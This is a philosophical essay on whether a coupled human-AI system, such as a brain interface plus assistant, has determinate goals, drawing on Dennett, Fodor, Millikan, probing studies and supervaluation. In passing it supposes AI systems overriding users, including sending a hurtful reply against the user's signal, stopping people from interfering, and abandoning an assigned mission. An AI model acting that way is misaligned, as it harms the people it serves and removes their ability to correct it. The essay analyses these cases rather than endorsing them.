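One way to decide between interpretations of a coupled system's goals is to test the system in conditions where the interpretations make different predictions. Another is to look inside the system to see how it arrives at its choices. Asking it what it wants only produces more of the output that people disagree about.

### Higher stakes and a third option

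Conflict cases already separate H (one agent that wants what the person wants) from A (one agent that wants what the assistant's objective favours), and both from J (one agent with both goals) and T (two agents and a coin toss). They can't separate J from T, because J and T both give each option a probability of 1/2. To separate those two, investigators have to change something that would affect the choice of a single agent with a combined goal but not the result of a coin toss.

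Suppose the person and the assistant disagree about lunch, and the assistant recommends a dish containing nuts, to which she is allergic. She cares ten times as much as usual, so her option scores 10 points on $u_H$ instead of 1. J's agent now compares 10 with 1 and takes her option every time. Under T, the coin still comes up for each side half the time. Investigators could instead multiply the assistant's reward for its dish by ten, and J's agent would then take the assistant's option.

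They could also add a third option. Suppose the person wants soup, the assistant recommends pizza, and a sandwich would be worth 0.7 points to each. The sandwich scores 1.4 in total, against 1 for soup or pizza, so J's agent orders the sandwich. T's coin only decides whose favourite is ordered, so T predicts soup or pizza.

| Conflict case | H | A | J | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Person's option | Assistant's option | Either, 1/2 each | Either, 1/2 each |
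| Person's stakes ten times higher | Person's option | Assistant's option | Person's option | Either, 1/2 each |
| Assistant's stakes ten times higher | Person's option | Assistant's option | Assistant's option | Either, 1/2 each |
| Third option worth 0.7 to each | Person's favourite | Assistant's favourite | Third option | Either favourite, 1/2 each |

J and T make different predictions in every row but the first, and no two interpretations make the same predictions in every row. If the output followed the person in ten conflicts where her stakes were higher, that would match what H and J predict with certainty, while T gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the output then followed the assistant in ten conflicts where the assistant's stakes were higher, both sets of results would fit J, but the second would contradict H.

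But the defenders can revise their interpretations. If the split stays even whatever the stakes, J's defender can say that the composite wants to satisfy as many of its components' preferences as possible, however strong they are, or that it doesn't know about the stakes. The interface receives only the names of two options, so the person's knowledge of her allergy never reaches the point where the choice happens. If the stakes do affect the output, T's defender can replace the coin with something like an auction, in which the agent with more to gain usually wins. H's defender can say that the composite makes fewer mistakes when the person has a lot to lose, and that the assistant interferes more when its own reward is high.

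T's defender has an especially good reply to the sandwich case. A coin toss between soup and pizza is worth 1/2 to each agent on average, so both do better by agreeing on a sandwich worth 0.7. If the sandwich is worth $c$ to each, they will agree on it when $c > 1/2$, and J's agent takes it when $2c > 1$, which is the same condition.

Investigators could then offer a lopsided compromise, worth 0.9 to the person and 0.3 to the assistant. J's agent would accept it because the total is 1.2. The assistant would refuse it and insist on tossing the coin, which is worth 0.5 to it. But if lopsided compromises favour each side equally often, an agreement to accept all of them gives each agent an average of 0.6, which again beats the coin. Two agents who kept to this agreement would behave exactly like J's one agent. Offering a third option can therefore refute the claim that the composite tosses a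 coin in every disagreement, but not the broader claim that it contains two agents.

An interpretation revised to fit a result did not predict that result, and an interpretation that did predict it deserves credit. Investigators can ask each defender to write down the revised version before the next test. That would probably eliminate the weaker revisions, but an interpretation of the system as two agents with a standing agreement and an interpretation of it as one agent with a combined goal could both pass every further test.

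More awkwardly, the interface in the two-option case has no way to order a sandwich. Engineers would have to rewrite it first, and its choice would then depend on the rule they wrote. If they programmed it to add up the scores, it would order the sandwich, but they would have given J's goal to the composite instead of discovering it there.

### Predicting what a system has not yet done

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer could predict what an agent will do in unobserved conditions from its behaviour alone. They assume that the agent is guided by a model of the world and acts on beliefs about the effects of its actions. From this they derive bounds on its behaviour in new environments, which set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data. Arghal and colleagues say prediction is difficult because the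 agent's model may not match the world and because the new conditions may differ from those in which the observer collected the data.

A much simpler bound shows the general idea. Suppose an observer has watched the composite only when the person and the assistant agreed, and it always gave the person what she wanted. The observer now has to predict how often it will do so in a setting where a fraction $q$ of the choices are conflicts. If it behaves as before when they agree, and nothing is known about the rest, then

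$$1 - q \;\le\; \text{how often she gets what she wants} \;\le\; 1.$$

The answer lies between 90% and 100% if conflicts occur in 10% of choices, and between 50% and 100% if they occur in half. Observing more agreed choices would not narrow either range. Only a conflict, or a further assumption about the composite, could do that.

An assistant's beliefs make its goals harder to determine. Suppose two assistants both recommend whatever the user accepts fastest. One wants fast acceptance, while the other wants the user to be satisfied and believes that people accept things fastest when they are satisfied. The two behave alike as long as this belief is true. If a tired user starts accepting everything just to finish, the first assistant has no reason to change, and the second will change only if it notices that its belief has become false.

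We could tell a system's possible goals apart more easily if we knew what the system believed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that we can sometimes work out a capable agent's beliefs about its environment from its policy. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment and does reasonably well at any goal an experimenter gives it, including goals that take many steps.

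Suppose the experimenter wants to know how likely the agent thinks a door is to open when pushed. The agent has to choose between two goals for 100 pushes, having the door open at most $k$ times or having it open more than $k$ times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the result it thinks is more likely. An agent that puts the probability at 0.7 will choose the second goal when $k$ is well below 70 and the first when $k$ is well above it. The value of $k$ at which it switches reveals its estimate. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach in one step may have no such model.

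Here the experimenter sets the goal and infers the agent's picture of the environment, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the observer knows the environment and infers the goal. With a coupled system we usually know neither. Researchers can tell a participant which block to move or give the assistant a new objective, but once the coupled system follows those instructions, its behavior no longer shows what goal it had before.

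The method could still test excuses made on H's behalf. A defender of H might say that the assistant overrules the person because it misjudges what she wants. Finding that the assistant has an accurate model of her wishes would rule out that excuse.

Bellot and colleagues had to assume a world model before they could predict anything new. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who thinks that natural selection gives mental states their content, explains why some such assumption is necessary. She imagines a mostly hidden sheet of paper. The ink marks on the visible part look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be silly to expect the hidden part to look like the rest of Stockholm unless someone drew the marks as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we suppose that something designed the system to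 act sensibly.

The even split in the two-option case is evidence of different things depending on why engineers made the choice random. If they meant it as a compromise between user and assistant, we can expect the composite to make other compromises. But if it was a stopgap to keep the screen from freezing, we can learn very little from the ten outputs about the composite's goals for sandwiches.

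### Three machines with the same outputs

Looking inside a system could reveal facts that no output shows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation about anything. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. After each remark from the human, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and types the next line. The list would be far too long for anyone to build such a machine. If someone did, its replies would be as sensible as an intelligent person's, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

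For the two-option case, a list like Block's would have only three lines: show left if both inputs name left, show right if both name right, and otherwise pick at random.

The second machine adds up points. It gives one to the option the person signals for and one to the option the assistant recommends, then outputs the option with more points, breaking ties at random. The third machine switches between the two inputs. It tosses a coin at the start of each choice to decide which input to connect to the output, and ignores the other. All three machines output the agreed option when the inputs agree, and each option half the time when they conflict.

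If internals count, these machines seem to differ just as J and T do. The adding machine combines two scores and picks the option with the best total, as J requires, while the switching machine lets one component or the other determine the choice, as T requires. The list neither combines scores nor switches between components.

Interpretivists can take this difference into account. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about the subject, including any stored total. Even an interpretivist who counts only actual and possible behaviour could distinguish the second machine from the third if both would accept a third option without being rewritten, since the adding machine would order the sandwich. Dennett's version is stricter. As Millikan reads him, ascribing beliefs and desires to a system implies nothing about its mechanism, and he could accept even a giant look-up chart as having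 beliefs.

Jerry Fodor's account is the clearest alternative. His *Psychosemantics* (1987) argues that beliefs and desires are relations to representations inside the head. To want tea is to have an inner representation that means "I have tea" and plays the causal role of a desire. Together with a representation that means "the tea is in the left cup", it causes the person to reach to the left. Believing that one has tea involves the same representation in a different causal role. On this view, premise 1 of the central argument is false, because the representation and its role make it true that someone wants tea, whatever an interpreter would say.

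On Fodor's account, investigators therefore have to find a representation with the right content and show that it causes the behaviour in the right way.

### Reading a model's beliefs and plans

Arghal and colleagues tried both when they reconstructed a language model's beliefs about the grids in which it had to reach a target. They trained small programs, called probes, to predict what each square contained. The best probe was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39% for a simpler one that only added up weighted signals. Even on the largest grids, the best probe's predictions of the model's and the target's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

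They then compared the model's activity before and after it had reasoned about its next move. The probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning. But a second kind of probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, against 25% for guessing. The model also seemed to plan ahead a little, since one probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

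So the model had something like a rough map and a plan. That doesn't show that they had the causal role Fodor requires. A speedometer needle shows a car's speed accurately, but moving the needle doesn't change the speed. To test whether the map affected the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the target was somewhere else. This changed its moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the words that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. They call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

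Their probes also reveal beliefs more directly than goals. A map with the target marked on it shows where the model believes the target is, but not that the model has the goal of reaching it. In any case, the prompt had instructed the model to go there.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's goals can be found inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each to separate one of two different pairs of point clouds. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict which task a network had learned, using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because networks with very different weights can do the same thing. They concede that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used.

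Raw weights were probably not a fair test. We can rearrange a hidden layer of ten units in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does, as long as each unit's connections move with it. Each arrangement gives a different list of weights, and the classifier had at most 1,000 examples from which to learn to ignore such differences. It would be simpler to identify the task by running each network on a few points that the two tasks classify differently. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise earlier work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, but that work used activations, the signals inside a network while it runs, so a failure with raw weights doesn't count strongly against it. It is also unclear whether a network that sorts points has a goal at all.

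Two of their other points are harder to answer. First, they cite an experiment in which activity in the brains of mice tracked how far each mouse had got through a task. Such a mouse could reliably reach its goal without any internal state that stands for the goal. Second, a mouse that seeks cheese may be aware only that it is looking for something yellow. If its goal depends partly on its surroundings, even a perfect record of its brain would leave out part of what determines that goal.

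In other work that Arghal and colleagues cite, researchers have read high-level features from models' internal activity and used them to monitor and steer the models. But these readings have to be interpreted. If a monitor reports that an assistant "wants the user to accept quickly", we would need to know whether it would have reported something else had the assistant only expected quick acceptance. The human implants described so far record attempts to speak or move, which falls well short of showing what someone wants.

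### What an inner state is for

Suppose researchers found a state in the assistant that drives its recommendations. In its training, quick acceptance and satisfied users always went together, so the state responds to both. Its causal role under those conditions can't show which of the two it represents. Millikan answers by asking what the state is for, which depends on its history.

Millikan's example is the frog, which flicks out its tongue whenever a small dark spot moves across its retina. The spot is usually the shadow of a fly. Millikan argues that the frog's inner signal is about flies or food rather than dark spots, because it helped frogs survive only when there was a fly. She admits that it is vague whether the content is a fly, nourishment or certain proteins. But she thinks this vagueness is local and doesn't spread through everything the animal believes and wants, whereas on the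 views of Quine and Davidson it does.

Millikan also warns against confusing poor evidence about a history with a history that is itself unclear. If a company has lost the records of how it trained an assistant, nobody may ever learn what one of the assistant's internal states is for. The goal would then be underdetermined by the evidence, but it would still be determinate.

But some histories are themselves unclear. The peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. In Millikan's view, a sense organ under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information would have equivocal content. An assistant rewarded in training for both user satisfaction and subscription renewals may contain states of this kind, and no inspection would make their content definite.

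Dennett accepts that history matters and uses it to argue that inspecting a mechanism can't be enough. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone takes it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. The machine works as before, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. If the new owners chose the machine because it can detect balboas, it does its new job correctly from the first coin. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may later come to rely on it. In Dennett's view, nothing inside the machine distinguishes these cases.

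The same could happen to the interface. Suppose a company builds it to let people say what they want. If the output follows the assistant in a conflict, the interface is then malfunctioning, as H implies. Later the company notices that these malfunctions increase subscriptions and keeps the design for that reason. The circuits haven't changed, but producing such outputs is now part of the interface's purpose, which fits A better. Dennett thinks it would be a mistake to ask exactly when such a change happens.

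Fodor objected that accounts like these leave content too indeterminate, since they can't separate "fly here" from "fly or small dark object here". Dennett replies that the conditions under which frogs evolved often do separate such meanings. When they don't, he thinks there is no fact about what the frog's signal means. He illustrates this with frogs in a zoo where keepers launch food pellets past them. After some generations, frogs whose eyes detect pellets well have left more descendants, and the signal has acquired a new function.

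A system can also come to act against the purpose it was made for. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate until then in a capsule that needs energy and protection. They could build a fixed shelter in a promising spot, but the spot might turn out to be a bad one. Or they could build a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves away from danger. Other people have had the same idea, so the robot will meet others, some of which compete with it for fuel.

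The owner can't foresee these encounters, so the robot has to work out its own plans from its overriding purpose of keeping its passenger alive. It might spend a century on an alliance that fails. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause and let the passenger die.

At that point the two approaches lead to different conclusions. If the robot's history determines its goals, its purpose is to protect the passenger and it is malfunctioning when it abandons him, but if its behaviour determines them, it has acquired a new goal and is pursuing it intelligently. Opening the robot might reveal that a representation of the new cause guides its movements. Fodor could call that representation the robot's goal, but the passenger would still have good reason to call the robot broken.

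Dennett wanted to show that the robot's goals could derive from its passenger's and still be as real as anyone's. He held that people are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection built them as survival machines for their genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, he was surprised that other philosophers dismissed this, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, disagrees about the biology. An animal might inherit a useful trait that its mother got from a mutation. The death of an uncle who lacked the trait doesn't explain why the animal has it. Some philosophers of biology infer that selection only removes traits and never explains why an individual has them. Nanay doesn't treat this argument as conclusive, but points out that Dennett's comparison works only if it is wrong. The objection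 has less force against a trained AI model, because training repeatedly changes the same model and so helps explain why it has the states it has.

### From the components to the whole

Suppose researchers had perfect tools and a complete history. Suppose they found that the person wants soup, and that a representation of soup plays the role Fodor describes. They also found that the assistant wants quick acceptance, and its training confirmed that the state they had identified has this function. All four interpretations would still be possible, because they disagree about which of these goals, if any, belong to the coupled system.

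Dennett thought that evidence about parts could support claims about a whole. In a passage that Millikan quotes, he compares looking for content in the parts of a brain with investigating the British Empire, the CIA or IBM. Someone who suspects the CIA of a bad motive can support the charge by finding suitable beliefs and intentions among the people who act for it. Millikan replies that natural selection designed people to be rational but certainly did not design the CIA. So a definite principle may settle what a person's inner states represent, even if there is none for an organisation.

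The human-AI pair resembles the CIA in this respect. Natural selection shaped the person and training shaped the assistant, but neither shaped the pair. Millikan allows that something natural selection designed, such as an engineer, can design a rational system. A history of the pair would then have to explain how the engineers meant the person's goals and the assistant's goals to combine, and the engineers may never have thought about that.

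The interface where the components' contributions meet is a better place to look than either component. If it were the switching machine, that would support T, and if it were the adding machine, that would seem to support J. But even the adding machine could be interpreted another way, because its points could stand for evidence instead of things the composite wants.

On this interpretation, the composite wants only what the person wants, as in H, and treats the signal and the recommendation as evidence of her wishes. Suppose the two are independent and the composite takes each as favouring the option it indicates by odds of 9 to 1. If both indicate the same option, the combined odds are $9 \times 9$, or 81 to 1, so the composite outputs that option. If they disagree, the odds are $9 \times \frac{1}{9}$, or even, and it picks at random. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms,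 so a machine that adds one point for each piece of evidence does this calculation exactly. H then fits all 100 outputs.

The odds are correct for the recommendation, which names the option the person wants in 90 choices out of 100, but wrong for the signal, which always names it. The principle of charity counts against an interpretation on which the composite so badly underrates its best evidence. A's defender can make the same argument with the roles reversed, with the composite underrating the recommendation instead.

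These interpretations could lead to different predictions if the recommendations became no better than chance as a guide to the person's wishes. An agent that wanted to serve her and could learn would stop counting them, so the output would always follow her signal. J's agent would keep counting them, because it also wants what the assistant's objective favours. But an interface with fixed weights would keep splitting the conflicts evenly. J's defender expects that, and H's defender can say that the composite has a false belief it cannot revise. Neither disputes what the person wants or what the assistant's objective is, so no finding about her brain or the assistant's program would change either one's mind.

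## Whether ordinary people's goals are indeterminate too, and what follows

A man says he wants to write a novel. He writes on half of his free evenings and watches television on the others, and neither his mood nor his workload predicts which. One friend thinks he wants to write but is lazy. Another thinks he wants to relax and writes only out of guilt. A third thinks he wants both equally, and a fourth says he has two selves who take turns. These are roughly interpretations H (one agent that wants what the person wants), A (one agent that wants what the assistant's objective favours), J (one agent with both goals) and T (two agents and a coin toss), applied to a single human being instead of the composite.

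If rival interpretations show that the composite has no determinate goal, they seem to show the same about this man. But people plainly have goals, so a critic can say that the central argument proves too much and must contain a mistake.

Some human cases resemble the composite even more closely. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy whose brain hemispheres could no longer exchange information normally. When researchers asked each hemisphere separately what he wanted to be, the right answered automobile racer and the left answered draftsman. Zohny and Savulescu add that one could view any healthy mind as a merger of "mini-minds", each with its own job, such as language or memory.

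### Accepting the result for people

Quine accepted that his own language was as indeterminate as a foreign one. Hossein Khani explains Quine's argument in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. If we translate an English sentence into an unknown language with one dictionary, then translate the result back with a rival dictionary, "There is a rabbit" may come back as "There is an undetached rabbit part". An English speaker's words therefore have rival interpretations too. Dennett thought the same about beliefs and desires, which is why he used an ordinary person, Ella, as his example.

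The man can have many determinate goals even if one question about them has no answer. His friends agree that he wants to eat, to keep his job and to see the novel finished rather than burnt. They disagree about what his evenings in front of the television reveal about his goals. To refute the claim that some questions about a person's goals have no answer, a critic would need to show that they all do, which is much less obvious than that people have goals.

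Dennett also explains why people's goals look more definite than they are. He borrows from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who likened a statement to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. "I want to write a novel" is a definite sentence because words are separate, definite things. The state that led the man to say it may be a mix of hopes and habits that no sentence describes exactly.

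The position stays modest only if standards such as charity rule out most of the rival interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if we may choose any planner, every goal fits the man's behaviour, even the goal of never writing a word.

It also complicates the two-option case, which assumed that the person definitely wants one of the options each time. If her wants are sometimes indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether she and the assistant disagreed, and so no fact about whether a particular choice was a conflict case. Whatever is unsettled about her wants would then be unsettled in H too.

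### Needs and self-report

Someone who finds this hard to accept can argue that coupled systems' goals are less determinate than people's. An interpreter of the novelist has evidence beyond how he spends his evenings. The novelist has needs, such as food, rest and company, which make some desires much more plausible than others. He can also say what he wants and whether he regrets watching television. Smith and colleagues draw a similar contrast between animals, whose drives are fairly certain, and language models, whose drives are not.

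Neither needs nor self-report can easily serve as evidence of a composite's goals. The needs belong to the person, and people dispute whether the composite has them too. If the person answers aloud, she tells us what she herself wants, which was not in doubt. If she answers through the interface, the assistant helps to write the answer. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, recommends calling the output of systems that paraphrase or predict "co-expression" rather than literal transcription. Another review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), warns against assuming that synthetic speech represents the user's intent when generative processing contributes to it.

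People who can type freely also give odd accounts of joint work. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a tool that helps people write supportive replies to others online. One participant called the result "about a 50-50 effort between the AI and myself", while another felt they had mostly been editing the AI's work. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites research in which people often felt no authorship of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. A user who says "we both wanted that" may only be telling us how she likes to describe the collaboration.

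The AI can also change the intention that a person reports. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) classifies the ways control over a user's intention passes to a system. One way is for the system to generate the options, since a different list would have produced a different intention. A woman who sees only pizza and noodles on the screen may say, sincerely and accurately, that she wants noodles, though she would have wanted soup if the assistant had listed it.

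Realists about goals treat needs and self-reports only as evidence, so they can accept that a system without them may still have a definite goal that is hard to discover. Interpretivists count needs and self-reports among the facts that the best interpretation has to fit. When there are fewer such facts, more interpretations will fit equally well, so interpretivists have a reason to expect more indeterminacy in composites than in people.

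Those who think a coupled human-AI system has indeterminate goals have no reason to assume that people's goals are determinate, because a person's self-report can also come from only one part of a system. When researchers show a word only to the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, the patient typically reports seeing nothing, yet the left hand picks out the matching object. If the researchers ask why, the patient may make up a reason. In most people, the hemispheres share information, so the part that speaks usually knows what the rest is doing. A human-AI system whose parts shared as much information might be no harder to interpret than a person.

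### Knowing what one wants

Another response is to reject interpretivism. Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, argues this way against Quine, who considered only the stimuli that reach a speaker and the sounds the speaker is disposed to make in response. On those assumptions, Searle argues, there would be no difference, even for the speaker, between meaning a rabbit and meaning a temporary stage of a rabbit. But he knows from his own case that there is a difference, so he rejects the assumptions. Simon Blackburn similarly insisted that he knows what he means when he says rabbits are good to eat.

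The argument also applies to goals. An observer may be unsure whether the woman who takes the left of two cups wants tea or coffee, but she doesn't have to watch herself to find out. The critic need not claim that people always know what they want, because Premise 1 would be false if even one person knew what they wanted when the best interpretations left it open.

Hossein Khani replies that Searle is asking Quine to admit facts about meaning beyond the physical ones, which Quine's whole philosophy excludes. He thinks one can explain people's special authority about their own words without taking a position on whether meanings are determinate. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, also argues that a behaviourist can accommodate what people learn by introspection without giving up indeterminacy.

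An interpretivist about goals can reply more easily that the woman who knows she wants tea is also disposed to say so, to sniff the cup and to be disappointed by coffee. These facts favour the sensible interpretation, so interpretation may settle what she wants. In *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, Smith (2006) reports that critics find Davidson's account too third-personal, but argues that Davidson's own work contains the materials for one that gives the speaker a larger role. Interpretivists about goals could adopt a similar compromise by requiring any acceptable interpretation to respect what the subject is aware of wanting.

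Even if the critic is right, this wouldn't give the composite a determinate goal of its own. The person is aware of wanting her option, but nothing in the two-option case suggests that the composite is also aware of wanting something. Someone who thinks first-person knowledge makes goals determinate should probably conclude that the person has goals and the composite itself has none.

### Truth on every acceptable interpretation

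If interpretivism withstands objections and several interpretations are equally good, some statements about the composite's goals may still be true. Philosophers of vagueness identify such statements with a method called supervaluationism.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses an artificial word, "nice", as an example. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 14, but we could complete it to make 14 nice or not nice. Fine proposes, roughly, that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, but "14 is either nice or not nice" is true, because it is true however we complete the definition.

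The method keeps the logical connections between unclear statements. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are both neither true nor false. But "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of making the two words precise lets both apply to the blob.

Byrne's repair of premise 1 applies the same idea to interpretations. Suppose H and A are the only acceptable interpretations of the composite, each with whatever slips it needs. When the components agree on an option, both interpretations imply that the composite wants it, so it is true that the composite wants it. The claim that the composite pursues the person's goals and not the assistant's is true on H and false on A, so it is neither true nor false.

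These verdicts change if we also accept J or T.

| Statement | H and A acceptable | H, A and J acceptable | All four acceptable | Only J and T acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent in the system wants the agreed option | True | True | True | True |
| The composite itself wants the agreed option | True | True | Neither | Neither |
| The person's goals govern | Neither | Neither | Neither | False |
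| Either the person's goals govern or the assistant's do | True | Neither | Neither | False |
| The composite itself has both goals | False | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Adding J makes it an open question whether only one component's goals govern. Adding T has a larger effect, because under T the composite is not an agent and has no goals, even when its components agree. But if we reject H and A, perhaps because slips in half of all conflicts are too many to allow, the claim that the person's goals govern becomes plainly false.

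The fourth row is odd when only H and A are acceptable, because it is then true that one component's goals govern, but not true of either component that its goals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar discomfort about the word "child". Supervaluationists have to say that somebody was a child at some number of days old and not a day later, and then add, unofficially, that they don't mean there is a sharp boundary. A rival view, subvaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one acceptable interpretation, and false if it is false on at least one, so "the person's goals govern" is both true and false.

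Accepting many interpretations doesn't commit anyone to such gaps or overlaps. According to *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*, Quine thought that some sentences are true on one acceptable assignment of meanings and false on another, but he did not allow sentences that are neither true nor false.

A more serious difficulty is that the method requires a list of acceptable interpretations but provides no way to draw one up. Fine officially treats admissibility as a basic notion. That is reasonable for a word like "bald", because competent speakers reject any definition on which Yul Brynner isn't bald. There is no such settled usage for composites. Someone who values accurate forecasts may exclude H, someone who values intelligible desires may keep it, and the two will fill in the table differently. They can use supervaluation to work out what follows from each list, but not to settle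 which list is right.

### What this means for merging with AI

Elon Musk, founder of the implant company Neuralink, thinks humans and machines will become one, according to Vance in *The Merge*. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, quotes Tim Urban's 2017 account of how Musk imagines this. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", although the limbic system is only one part of the brain. Someone whose implanted AI solved a problem would likewise say "I got it", and would experience a disagreement with the AI as an internal debate.

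niplav objects that nobody has explained what merging would consist of. Most proposals amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. If an implant doubles the speed at which people can supervise an AI, the benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. The comparison with hunger is also weak, because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the rest of the brain with goals of its own. An AI whose goals differ from the person's would have a reason to stop the person from interfering, and an AI that already shares them doesn't need the merger to align it.

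In the two-option case, H, A and J all predict that when the user and the AI agree, the AI will do what the user wants and the user will be happy. Supporters of merging would presumably cite composites that work this well, but their success doesn't show whose goals govern. We would learn no more about that if the user and the AI disagreed less often, though the user would get what she wants more often.

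Conflicts might also become rarer because her wishes have moved towards what the assistant offers. If its suggestions feel like her own thoughts, as Musk expects, she may not notice the change. Nagarajan proposes experiments that would help, in which researchers keep the decoded brain signals fixed and change only the assistance, for example by comparing the decoder alone with the decoder plus automatic completion. Any difference in the output then comes from the assistance and not from what the person was trying to do.

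Merging with an AI might also change who the person is. Zohny and Savulescu discuss only mergers between two people, but they argue that a sudden merger could end an existing psychological identity and create a new one, while a gradual merger might preserve it. If merging with an AI could also create a new identity, H would be ambiguous unless we specified whether "what the person wants" means what she wanted before the merger or what her successor wants now.

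A merged system's actions are determinate even if its goals are not. Suppose the person signals for a kind reply to her sister, but the assistant recommends a sarcastic one, and the interface sends it and hurts the sister. On H, the system made a mistake, while on A it got what it wanted. On both, it went against the person's signal and hurt her sister. We can also count how often the assistant's recommendation overrides the person's signal, even if we haven't decided what the system wants.

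This indeterminacy makes the case for merging harder to state than the case against it. Sam Altman's hope that a merge would avoid a conflict between humans and AI depends on the merged system pursuing what people care about. If it is neither true nor false that the person's goals govern, he can't count on that. A critic can't truthfully say that the AI's goals govern either, but only needs to show that people would often lose when the stakes are high.

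Indeterminacy also would not protect anyone. If the AI removed the person's influence, it would win every conflict between them, and A would predict the composite much better than H. The composite might then have determinate goals, namely the AI's.

### Choosing an interpretation for a purpose

Dennett thinks that when two real patterns fit someone equally well, the observer chooses between them on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". If he is right, people with different purposes might reasonably choose different interpretations of the same human-AI system.

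Someone who only wants to predict the next output can use J or T, which give the right odds. An engineer may prefer H and treat every output that goes against the user as a fault to repair. Dennett's copy-editing example is similar, since an editor who sees a misspelling corrects it. T or the tool description seems best for assigning blame, because we need to separate what the person did from what the assistant and its makers did. *From Neurons to Conversation* notes that responsibility for a harmful output may be spread across users, clinicians, developers and institutions.

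The obvious objection is that interested parties will choose whichever interpretation suits them. A manufacturer could use H to advertise that the device does what you want, and again to argue that the sarcastic message was the user's. It could use A to tell investors how well the device holds people's attention. The user might take credit for the replies that went well and say that the AI wrote the others.

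Some dependence on interests is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a theory on which a dandelion is a weed to someone who looks after a lawn but not to a farmer who grows dandelions for food. Both can be right because each decides about their own land. The manufacturer and the sister need a single verdict about the same message, so letting each of them choose would not work.

Courts already face a similar problem when laws are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such laws seem to give judges discretion, which pleases people who think judging is partly creative and alarms those who want laws, not individuals, to decide. A manufacturer choosing how to interpret its own product has a stake in the outcome, which a judge is not supposed to have.

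One remedy is to choose the interpretation before anyone knows the result. A contract could require the device to follow the user in every conflict and the manufacturer to pay when it doesn't. That would commit the manufacturer to H as a standard for the product, whatever goals the composite has, if any. Nagarajan uses a similar safeguard in a test for assistance that has gone wrong. The criteria are better short-term performance together with a loss on goals that the user or a clinician specified in advance. If the goals weren't specified in advance, a company could redefine them afterwards to match whatever its device had improved.

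Assigning blame may not require interpreting the composite at all. A court can ask what the user signalled, what the company trained the assistant to do, whether either could have foreseen the message, and whether the user had a chance to stop it. It could answer some of these questions from a log of the signals and recommendations, though the parties may still disagree about how much each one matters.
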